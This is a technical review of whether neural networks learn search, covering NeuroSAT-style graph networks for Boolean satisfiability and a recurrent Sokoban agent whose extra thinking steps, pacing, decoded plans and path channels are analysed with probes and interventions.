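The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Solvers usually read the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, give an example with three clauses, which looks like this with the variables renamed:

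(not a or b) and (b or not c) and (a or c).

Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy it, namely those in which b is true and at least one of a and c is true. A standard solver assigns values one by one and backtracks when it fails:

1. Set b to false.
2. The first clause now requires a to be false, and the second requires c to be false.
3. This violates the third clause, so go back and set b to true.
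4. The first two clauses now hold. Set a to true, and the third holds too.

This is search in the narrow sense, because the solver builds partial assignments, tests them and drops the ones that fail. It can also prove that a formula has no solution by ruling out every possible assignment.

Local search, the other common method, starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. It can get stuck. If a, b and c are all false, only the third clause is violated, but changing any single variable still leaves one violated clause. Changing a and b together would solve the formula. Local-search programs use random moves to get out of such assignments. They cannot prove that no solution exists.

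### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT receives a formula as a graph, with one node for every literal and one for every clause. The example has six literal nodes and three clause nodes. Edges connect each literal to the clauses that contain it and to its own negation. Every node holds a vector of 128 numbers, which the network updates in rounds:

1. Each clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its vector.
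2. Each literal adds up the messages from its clauses, reads the vector of its negation and updates its own vector.

All literals share one set of weights and all clauses share another, and both sets stay the same in every round. NeuroSAT is therefore a recurrent network in which each round is one iteration, and it accepts formulas of any size. After the last round, it turns each literal's vector into one number, called a vote. The average vote determines whether the output is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The training data labeled each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and included no satisfying assignments.

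The training formulas came in pairs. A program added random clauses to a formula until a conventional solver found it unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable counterpart. The two differ in only one literal out of about a thousand, so a network cannot tell them apart by crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

Selsam and colleagues trained the network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, always using 26 rounds of message passing per formula. On new formulas with 40 variables and about 200 clauses, it was right 85% of the time. It classified 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas correctly, but only 73% of the satisfiable ones.

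### Reading assignments from the vectors

When the network's output was "satisfiable", the literals' vectors had nearly always separated into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues located the cluster centres with a standard algorithm, then checked which centre better fitted each variable and which better fitted its negation. This assigned each variable to a cluster but didn't show which cluster stood for "true", so they tried both possibilities and checked each resulting assignment against the formula.

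One of the two assignments was correct for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, almost as many as the network classified correctly. NeuroSAT therefore generally finds a solution rather than merely recognizing formulas that look satisfiable, although it was not directly trained to do so.

### More rounds and unfamiliar formulas

A formula with 200 variables has 2¹⁶⁰ times as many possible assignments as one with 40. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas with the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% with four times as many rounds. A wider receptive field probably doesn't explain the gain, because each literal shares clauses with dozens of others and information can reach almost the whole formula in two or three rounds.

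Selsam and colleagues also translated four kinds of graph problem into formulas, such as whether three colours are enough to colour a graph so that no two connected nodes match. The graphs averaged ten nodes. NeuroSAT ran for 512 rounds and solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas, which had more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable ones.

Survey Propagation, a hand-designed message-passing algorithm, solved none of them. Selsam and colleagues took this as a sign that NeuroSAT had learned a qualitatively different algorithm. But Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, point out that Survey Propagation often fails to converge on small formulas, whose graphs contain many short loops. Its failure here is therefore weak evidence about how NeuroSAT works.

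Extra rounds help only up to a point. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained a simpler network similar to NeuroSAT on formulas with up to 40 variables and let it run for up to 100 rounds. It solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 48% with 100, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Training on formulas with up to 100 variables raised the success rate at 400 variables to 36.5%. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the shape of the graphs, which forces information from many distant nodes into vectors of fixed size.

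Skenderi and colleagues trained a version of NeuroSAT to minimize violated clauses on random formulas near the point where solutions disappear. At test time, they gave it twice as many rounds of message passing as the formula had variables, which worked much better than a fixed 32 rounds. On formulas of the sizes used in training, it solved 84% of the satisfiable ones with three literals per clause and 48% of those with four. A classical local-search program solved 99.98% and 95%. On formulas with 1,024 variables, four times the training maximum, the network did worse, while the classical methods' results remained stable.

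### A sudden answer, but never a firm "no"

On a satisfiable formula, the literals at first vote "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. A few scattered literals then switch to "satisfiable". Suddenly nearly all of them vote "satisfiable" with high confidence, the two clusters appear, and the network stops changing. On formulas that the network classifies as unsatisfiable, the literals keep voting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for as long as it runs.

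Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT looks for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one. This conclusion fits the evidence well. They also wrote in their discussion that their work had "definitively established" that networks can learn discrete search. That does not follow from the evidence, because a gradual process can also produce a sudden change in the votes if the votes depend on whether the last few clauses are satisfied.

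NeuroSAT's 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas is also less impressive than it looks, because "unsatisfiable" is its default answer. It never becomes highly confident of that answer, and its vectors don't help construct a proof. *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (Chen and Yang, 2019) argues that such networks may be unable to certify that no solution exists, but leaves the question open.

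The same architecture can also learn a different method. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. It classified every test formula correctly. As far as they could tell, it did so by recognizing contradictions it had memorized, which is closer to lookup than to search.

### Continuous relaxation

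Later analyses compare NeuroSAT with methods that replace true and false with values in between. Let a, b and c now be numbers from 0 to 1, the probabilities that the three variables are true. The expected number of violated clauses in the example is then

E = a(1 − b) + c(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − c).

Gradient descent on E, starting from ½ for every variable, with a step size of ½ and values kept between 0 and 1, goes like this:

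| Step | a | b | c | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.02 |

After the second step, rounding the values makes all three variables true, which satisfies the formula. The procedure keeps only one set of values throughout and never tries setting b to false.

A semidefinite relaxation is a more powerful version of this idea. It gives each variable a vector of length 1 instead of a number, and adds a vector that stands for "true". It then moves the variables' vectors to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A variable counts as true if its vector ends up pointing roughly the same way as the "true" vector.

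Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, looked for this process in a simplified NeuroSAT with 16 numbers per vector. Across different formulas, the vectors of literals that ended up true moved to one region and those of false literals to another. On several hundred formulas with at most two literals per clause, they calculated the relaxation's score from the network's vectors after every round. The score rose as the network ran, but usually stayed below the score a dedicated solver reached.

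Almost any process that ends in a good assignment would raise the score, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. The network also does not simply perform gradient descent on an objective of this kind. When Hůla and colleagues optimized the vectors directly for a similar objective that also covers longer clauses, they classified about 65% of formulas correctly, compared with about 85% for the trained network. They say more research is needed to determine exactly how the messages change the vectors.

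Theory supports the idea that such networks could learn a relaxation. Yau, Karalias and colleagues prove in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (2023) that message-passing networks of moderate size can represent the best efficient approximation algorithms for a broad class of these problems. Their proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. The theorem doesn't establish that NeuroSAT learned a relaxation.

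Hůla and colleagues also compared the network with belief propagation, which passes messages to estimate the fraction of satisfying assignments in which each variable is true. In a single run, belief propagation solved 42% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas and the network solved 80%. On formulas derived from logic circuits, belief propagation solved 0.5% and the network 85%. Although the two methods send messages over similar graphs, the network evidently hasn't just learned standard belief propagation.

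### One assignment or several

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, tested more directly how the process unfolds. After every round, they read an assignment from NeuroSAT and a related network and counted how many variables had changed and how many clauses were violated. In early rounds, many variables changed at once and the number of violated clauses fell sharply. Later changes were small, and most runs settled on one assignment, though some got stuck on a wrong one.

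Li and colleagues liken this to GSAT, a greedy local-search program. GSAT checks the effect of each possible change and picks the best, so it compares candidates, though only neighbouring ones. NeuroSAT's sequence of assignments doesn't show any such comparison. Gradient descent also changes many variables at once, and it would produce a similar sequence if its values were rounded after every step.

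Li and colleagues also looked for signs of backtracking. Modern backtracking solvers add a new clause after each conflict to avoid repeating the mistake. The researchers gave the networks formulas that already contained such clauses. A backtracking solver would finish these formulas in only a few steps, but networks trained on ordinary formulas handled them poorly. This is indirect evidence against backtracking, since the added clauses also make the formulas unlike those in training.

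Unsatisfiable formulas provide a better clue. Because of how the program generates them, each has an assignment that violates only one clause. Mojžíšek and colleagues' network reached such an assignment on 96% of those with 40 variables. A process that reduces violations would do the same. This also explains why the network cannot establish that a formula is unsatisfiable. One remaining violation may mean that no solution exists, or that the network is stuck, as local search was in the three-clause example.

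The number of rounds the network needs is also evidence against its trying assignments one after another. On the formulas that Mojžíšek and colleagues' network solved, the median rose only from 13 rounds with 40 variables to 34 with 400. These medians exclude formulas it failed to solve within 100 rounds, but the time needed to test candidates in turn should grow much faster with the number of variables.

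The evidence therefore suggests that NeuroSAT gradually adjusts a single assignment rather than searching among several. In this report's terms, it most likely runs an iterative algorithm. It may still be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' broader sense, which includes gradient descent, if it explicitly represents something like the number of violated clauses. Mojžíšek and colleagues infer such an implicit objective from the network's behaviour, but have not yet derived it from the weights.

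### Adding search from outside

If the network adjusts one assignment and can get stuck, running it again from a different starting state should help. Hůla and colleagues solved 80% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas with one random start and 89% with 32. They reached 94% with 16 starts followed by a second pass, in which they fixed the variables whose vectors were closest to "true" or "false" and ran the network again on the rest of the formula. Mojžíšek and colleagues added a backtracking procedure that fixes the network's most confident values, works out their consequences and tries a stricter confidence threshold after a conflict. This raised accuracy on 100-variable formulas from 73% to 84%.

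These procedures search in the narrow sense, but researchers wrote them. The same applies to a recent successor, which Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*. After training on medium-sized formulas, their network solves 1.5 times as many hard formulas as NeuroSAT in a single run. One version of their method also keeps an explicit record of the values it has ruled out or committed to. When these values lead to a contradiction, a hand-written rule discards the whole partial solution and starts again.

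## A Sokoban agent given extra time before it moves

A network playing Sokoban changes the puzzle as it acts, sometimes irreversibly, whereas a maze or a logic formula stays the same while a network works on it. If extra time lets a network look further ahead, the benefit should be easy to see in such a game. Most of the evidence comes from the agent Guez and colleagues built and from later copies of it.

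### Why pushes need foresight

The agent moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided that the square beyond the box is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there permanently. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

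In the small level below, A is the agent, B a box, T a target, # a wall and a dot is open floor.

```
# # # # # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . . . # # # # # #
# . A B T . . B T #
# . . . # # # # # #
# # # # # # # # # #
```

Stepping right pushes the first box onto a target but makes the level unsolvable, because the box blocks the corridor and the agent can never get behind the second box to push it. In the 19-move solution, the agent walks around the first box, pushes it up from below, goes down the corridor to push the second box onto its target, then returns and pushes the first box down and to the right. Pushing the first box down at the start would trap it in a corner.

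The rewards encourage the mistake. In Guez and colleagues' version, the agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. Each step carries a small penalty, and the level ends after 120 steps.

### The agent

The main part of the agent is a stack of three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square of the board, and learned "gates" control how much of this memory it keeps and how much it overwrites. Before each move, the agent runs the stack three times with the same weights, which amounts to nine layers of computation. On each run, every layer receives the picture of the board and the whole-board summary mentioned earlier.

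The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the agent can continue a calculation while it walks. A thinking step gives it three more runs through the stack without changing the board. A final stage turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent by trial and error, without example solutions. This model-free training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than the agent had estimated, and less likely if they led to less. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new ordinary levels. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model of the game solved 84%.

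The repetition before each move was not essential. An agent with nine different layers, each used once per move, learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score. An agent with a single layer used nine times per move did worse.

### Waiting before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether more computation would help by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Five agents, run on the same 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, solved about 5% more of them with the extra steps. A simpler recurrent network, which compresses the board into a single list of numbers before processing it, did not improve. Memory and a pause are therefore not enough by themselves to produce the improvement, though this network was also much weaker at the game.

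The choice of levels probably makes the gain larger than it would be on a random sample. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small agent whose memory they wiped after every move, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. That agent could not continue its calculations from one move to the next, so the levels it failed may be the ones where extra time helps most. An agent that already solves 99% of ordinary levels has almost no room to improve on them.

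Guez and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a scalable strategy, which it carries out by repeating the same step. As with the maze networks, that strategy could be an iterative algorithm.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same design for two billion steps and found nearly the same effect. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the rate fell slightly with more than 16 thinking steps. Guez and colleagues ran a conventional tree search, guided by a small version of the agent, on the hardest set of levels. It solved 94% in ten hours, while the nine-layer agent, playing without any search program, solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The agent stops benefiting from extra time much sooner, after a handful of steps. That alone doesn't rule out search, since MuZero's scores also levelled off or fell in several games.

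The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On hard levels it grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was learning when to take time on its own. The agent may also have had less room to improve, because its success rate on medium levels without extra time rose from 48% at 100 million steps to 77% at the end of training.

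### What the extra time changes

Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing greedy pushes. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the extra steps, the agent put the first box on a target about four steps too early. With them, it placed the first three boxes later but the fourth sooner. In one example, the agent without thinking steps began with the wrong box and then blocked another box's path to its target. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that worked.

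Waiting did not always improve play. In another level, the agent solved the puzzle with or without thinking steps, but with them it chose a worse order and had to double back.

The levels that the agent solved only after more thinking steps also had longer shortest solutions. This is weak evidence that longer problems need more computation, because chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose that waiting merely gave the agent another try, and that each try succeeded on 90% of short levels and 50% of long ones. With equal numbers of both, the levels first solved on the third try would include about 14 long ones for every short one. Chance of this kind can't explain why the overall success rate rises with six thinking steps.

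Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed on each level with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search program that examines the most promising positions first. They found no clear relationship. An agent that worked through positions as A* does should need more steps on levels where A* examines more positions. The researchers acknowledge that the agent might still search in some other way.

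### Corridors of different lengths

Bush and colleagues trained their own agent of this design for 250 million steps and confirmed that up to five thinking steps helped on both medium and hard levels. To vary the length of the problem directly, they then built levels on the same pattern as the example above, with a tempting target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Each level came in four versions that differed only in the length of the corridor.

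| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

This is much better evidence that distance determines how much time the agent needs, because the greedy mistake is the same in every version. Bush and colleagues interpret it as a sign of search because, in their view, the agent has to work back from the far end of the corridor before it can discover that the first push would block the way.

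The times also fit a simpler explanation, in which information spreads along the corridor at a steady speed, as it does in flooding or in the hand rule for running parity. Each extra thinking step covers about four more squares, well below the nine that nine layers could in principle cover. However, a corridor has no branches, so a program that tried out sequences of moves might also need time in proportion to its length. The test shows that the agent's process takes longer over longer distances, but a corridor offers too few choices to show whether that process compares plans. The agent's memory provides better evidence on this point, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent stores planned pushes there.

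The gain also depends on how the layers are arranged. Bush and colleagues trained two more agents for 100 million steps each. Both perform nine layers of computation per move, but one has nine different layers and the other repeats a single layer nine times. With five thinking steps, the first agent solved 5.3% more medium levels. The second solved only 0.8% more, although it applies the same step far more often. Evidently, the repeated step also has to be good at the task for extra time to help much.

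### Pacing

Even when nothing forces it to, the agent sometimes takes extra time by walking in a small circle and returning to where it started without touching a box. It does this although the game deducts 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Training could easily reward this habit. A four-step cycle loses the agent 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so the cycle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points. The true threshold is somewhat different, partly because training discounts later rewards.

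Taufeeque and colleagues tested in several ways whether the cycles buy computation:

- **Thinking time at the start.** When they made the agent wait for six steps before it moved, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- **Thinking time in place of a cycle.** When the agent was about to walk in a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, which is the median length of a whole solution in the training set. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that this kind of replacement eliminated 82% of the cycles.
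- **Cheaper waiting.** They trained new agents that could choose to wait, at a cost between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The cheaper waiting was, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant.

The first two tests show that standing still has much the same effect as pacing, so any benefit the agent gets from a cycle does not depend on moving. They do not show that pacing is a strategy. An agent whose plan keeps changing might set off in one direction and then turn back, and standing still for a few steps would give the plan time to settle. Something like this happened in a simple test level with two equally good routes, where the agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left.

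In the test that reduced the penalty for waiting, the agents waited more, which is harder to explain as mere indecision. Taufeeque and colleagues also left out cycles that occur after the agent has placed its last box, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable often circles until time runs out. However, agents trained with a smaller penalty solved fewer levels, as few as 60% compared with 70%, a difference Taufeeque and colleagues treat as small. Some of the extra waiting may therefore come from weaker play.

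During training, the agent learned to pace, which gives it the same kind of pause as being made to stand still, even though each step carries a penalty. This makes it less likely that the original improvement was an accident of how the network responds to unfamiliar input.

A newer experiment supports the idea that these agents spread their calculations over several moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared Sokoban agents that keep their memory between moves with agents that do not. The agents with memory needed only two to four layers to reach their best performance. Those without it performed worse at every computing budget, and at the largest budget their performance was still improving at 16 layers. An agent with two layers began each level with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up over the next few moves.

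An agent can also adjust its computation without wasting any moves. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on the same set of levels. Before each move, it repeats its block of layers until its preferences among the actions almost stop changing. It succeeded about twice as often as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many weights. In levels that it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. Like pacing, these extra repetitions show that the agent spends more computation when more work remains, but they don't show what that work consists of.

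### More boxes

Guez and colleagues' second kind of evidence was extrapolation. They trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on boards of the same size with up to seven. At seven boxes, the large agent's success rate fell by 3.5% but stayed above 90%. The success rate of a small agent, with one layer that it runs once per move, fell by 18.5%. For an earlier model-based agent, which simulates possible futures, it had fallen by 34% in the same test.

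Going from four boxes to seven multiplies the possible arrangements of boxes, targets and agent by about 900,000, which makes it even less plausible that the agent relies on stored answers. But the test provides little evidence about search. The agent that explicitly looked ahead extrapolated worst, perhaps because it was a weaker player to begin with. A convolutional network can also handle an extra box by applying a rule it already has in one more place. Extra boxes make a level harder by getting in one another's way, but they don't necessarily make any route longer.

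The large agent also generalized better than the small one when training levels were scarce. With only 10,000, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the small agent did 33.5% worse. Guez and colleagues credit both capacity and repeated computation for the large agent's success, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

### Larger levels

Larger boards are a more demanding test because they can require longer routes. The original agent cannot play on them because its final stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. The layers with memory have no such limit, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final stage with a simple readout that estimates the next move from the activity at each square and combines the estimates across the board. They then tested the agent on a large collection of levels designed for human players, allowing up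 to 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 | 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 | 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 | 484 | 13% |

The agent solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of any level it had trained on, without further training of its layers. This is extrapolation, but it is inconsistent. The agent also solved fewer than half of the levels of familiar size, so size does not explain all of its failures. Many of these levels are hard for people too. The new readout also agreed with the original final stage on only 78% of moves in medium levels, and a single wrong move in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable.

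Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent between 2 and 128 thinking steps. In most of the collections, it gained a little from two to four steps and nothing from more, which is less than one might expect if all it needed for a bigger board was more time. But it solved one level only when it had 128 steps, and another only when it had 16 or fewer.

The clearest limit appeared in levels that are long but not complicated. The agent had to push boxes from one side of the board to targets on the other through vertical lanes that zigzag across it. It solved these levels on every board up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

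Given enough time, a flood fill would cover any zigzag, and a tree search with an accurate model of the game would find the way through. The agent needed more time in Bush and colleagues' corridors, but a lack of time does not explain its failures in the large zigzags. This suggests that whatever the agent passes from square to square fades or becomes garbled over long distances. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks, trained on boards of similar size, kept working on mazes 201 squares wide. If the Sokoban agent has learned a general procedure, its version works only over a limited range.

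## What the Sokoban agent computes in the extra time

Researchers cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it compares plans, but they can examine the numbers in its memory while it stands still. A probe, a simple model trained to predict one chosen piece of information from those numbers, can show what the agent has worked out so far. The probe may pick up information that the agent never uses, so researchers follow it with an intervention, in which they edit the numbers to change the probe's output and check whether the agent's moves change to match.

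### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict two facts about each square from the agent's memory: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either answer can also be "never". The right answers are known only after the level is over, so a probe that predicts them accurately is decoding the agent's intentions rather than the state of the board.

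The probes were too simple to compute the answers themselves. Each had 160 weights and took 32 numbers from the agent's memory for a single square. Probes on the second layer predicted pushes with an F1 score of at least 0.91 in every direction. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a probe misses a real push or predicts one that never happens. Probes given a three-by-three patch of the board instead of the agent's memory scored only about 0.4.

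The readings, drawn on the board, form chains of arrows that usually lead from boxes to targets. The agent doesn't seem to store a list of moves. Much larger probes, which used the agent's memory for the whole board to predict its move one to ten steps ahead, did only a little better than probes given the board alone.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect what the agent does. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They wrote "never" into the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the first set by the long route, and 56% to 81% of the second. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 30% of the first set and 4% to 32% of the second. Some of the effect may therefore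 come from disturbing the agent, but most of it comes from the content of the edit.

Another of their experiments used 200 corridor levels, in which a careless first push blocks the way to the second box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Instead of letting it wait, the researchers wrote a single arrow into its memory, either one that led into the corridor or one that moved the first box out of the way. When the edit had a suitable layer and strength, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. In these levels, the agent gains part of a plan by waiting, and it does just as well when given that part directly.

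In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder test, on 24,000 cases from difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. If h is the list of numbers at a square and p holds the probe's weights for "push up", the probe's reading is the product p · h. They replaced h with the nearest list whose reading is at least α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / |p|².

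For example, take h = (1, 0), p = (2, 1) and α = 7. The reading of h is 2 and |p|² is 5, so h′ = (3, 1), whose reading is 7. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

The agent moved the box as the edit directed in 49% of cases on average. Many failures occurred when the new push would have made the level obviously unsolvable, such as by trapping a box against a wall. The figure was 82.5% in the best case, which counted a success if an edit toward any of the three alternative directions worked without creating such a trap. Because that measure gives the edit three chances, the arrows' actual control over the agent lies somewhere between the two figures. Edits to the agent's own path worked much less often, 7% on average and 21% in the best case. The agent apparently plans mainly where the boxes will go and fits its own path to that plan.

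### Plans that grow from both ends

Both groups then tracked the plan while the agent stood still. Bush and colleagues found that the decoded arrows matched the agent's later moves better and better over five thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plans also grew longer.

The plan also improves while the agent paces. At the start of a cycle, the plan's F1 score averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same moment in levels where the agent was not pacing, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise, and the plan gained about two squares per step instead of 1.4. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

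Some chains of arrows start at a box and lengthen towards a target, while others start at a target and lengthen backward towards a box. Several chains grow at once. In the corridor levels, the agent at first plans the careless push. Meanwhile, arrows spread back from the far end of the corridor. When they reach the entrance, the agent changes its plan and moves the first box aside. This explains why longer corridors need more thinking steps.

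Bush and colleagues interpret such revisions as evaluation. In other examples, the agent plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one elsewhere, or it drops a short route it could never complete. They also changed the walls while the agent was playing. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the better route in three examples and missed it in two. They suggest that the agent treats some routes as finished. An agent that kept comparing routes would have had a reason to switch every time, so this agent seems to repair broken plans more reliably than it looks for better ones.

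The arrows and the benefit from extra time also emerge together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose arrows a probe could read more accurately also solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edited corridor levels.

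However, a network can form a plan without extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a large feed-forward network on the same game and decoded future box pushes from it with an F1 score of 84.5%, nearly the same as the 86.4% for the recurrent agent. The feed-forward network builds its plan from scratch before every move, largely in its early and middle layers, and the plan does not improve from one move to the next. In a sense, thinking steps do merely give the recurrent agent more layers in which to analyse the board, but in both networks that analysis consists of building a plan.

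### The missing score

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which would also involve assigning a value to each competing plan. They looked for these values in the Sokoban agent.

The agent estimates its future reward, and a probe that read its memory for the whole board could recover this estimate almost perfectly. Probes that read one square at a time recovered between 41% and 79% of its variation. If the agent scored rival routes, squares on a good route might carry a higher value than squares on a bad one, but the researchers saw no such pattern. A probe that read only the memory's average over the board did almost as well as the one that read all of it. The researchers think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, since the length of the plan largely fixes the total reward, and this would make the value an estimate for one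 plan rather than a comparison of several.

They also did not find the agent holding several plans at once. In one level, it first planned to push a box down and to the right, then replaced that plan with a different route.

Their remaining evidence was the comparison with A*, which had shown no clear relationship. Their version of A* judged a position by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. It does unnecessary work on levels where this estimate is misleading, so an agent with a better estimate could search and still show no correlation. A* also examines whole arrangements of boxes one after another, and there can be a huge number of these even in a small level, while arrows that spread over all squares at once take time proportional to the length of a route. The comparison is therefore evidence against a search like A*, but only weak evidence about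 other kinds of search.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with "low confidence", that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the one with the highest value. They added that most of their evidence is also consistent with search.

### How arrows grow, retreat and compete

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that the arrows the probes pieced together can be read directly from the outputs of the network's layers. Each layer's output consists of 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as "path channels". For example, a strong number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

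The researchers tested whether these path channels hold the plan by erasing what they carried over from the previous step, so that the agent had to rebuild them from the picture of the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. This difference was not only due to there being more path channels, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

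Because the plan lies in known channels, the weights that connect those channels show how the agent builds it:

1. Filters that read the picture of the board switch on the first arrows beside boxes, targets and the agent.
2. At each run through a layer, "extension" weights copy an arrow onto the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner, so routes go straight on where they can.
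3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The extension weights spread these too, back along the route that led to the obstacle, and the route fades.
4. Where arrows for different directions compete on the same square, each one weakens the others, and the strongest survives.

The third stage amounts to a form of backtracking. On a 20 by 20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread from the wall back to the junction, and the route grew along the other branch instead until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the agent planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit stopped the fading in 85% of cases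 in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for moves within about ten steps. The agent needs both kinds of channel because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The competition in the fourth stage occurs only among the channels for near moves. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, both appeared in the path channels after the first run. The slightly stronger one then suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed. So the agent can hold two partial plans at the same time and has a mechanism that picks one, which the 2024 paper could not find.

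The agent normally chooses the shorter of two routes because its arrows connect sooner, not because it compares lengths. In another level, the researchers loaded two unfinished routes into the agent's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two arrows. The agent completed both and kept the longer one, whose arrows happened to be stronger when they arrived. When the long route was missing three arrows and the short one two, the agent kept the short one.

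The weights that make directions compete formed early, between 10 and 19 million steps into a training run of two billion. Four other agents that the researchers trained independently also developed path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

### Why long routes failed

The path channels also explain why the agent fails on large zigzag levels however long it waits. On a 40 by 40 level, the arrows weakened with every square and disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. The agent had trained only on small boards, where its extension weights never had to carry a plan further than that.

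Waiting doesn't help because the arrows weaken as the plan gets longer. Suppose that each extension multiplies an arrow's strength by 0.8, and that an arrow with less than a tenth of the original strength has no effect. The plan then stops at 10 squares, whether the agent gets 10 runs or 1,000. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, and the plan reaches 56 squares.

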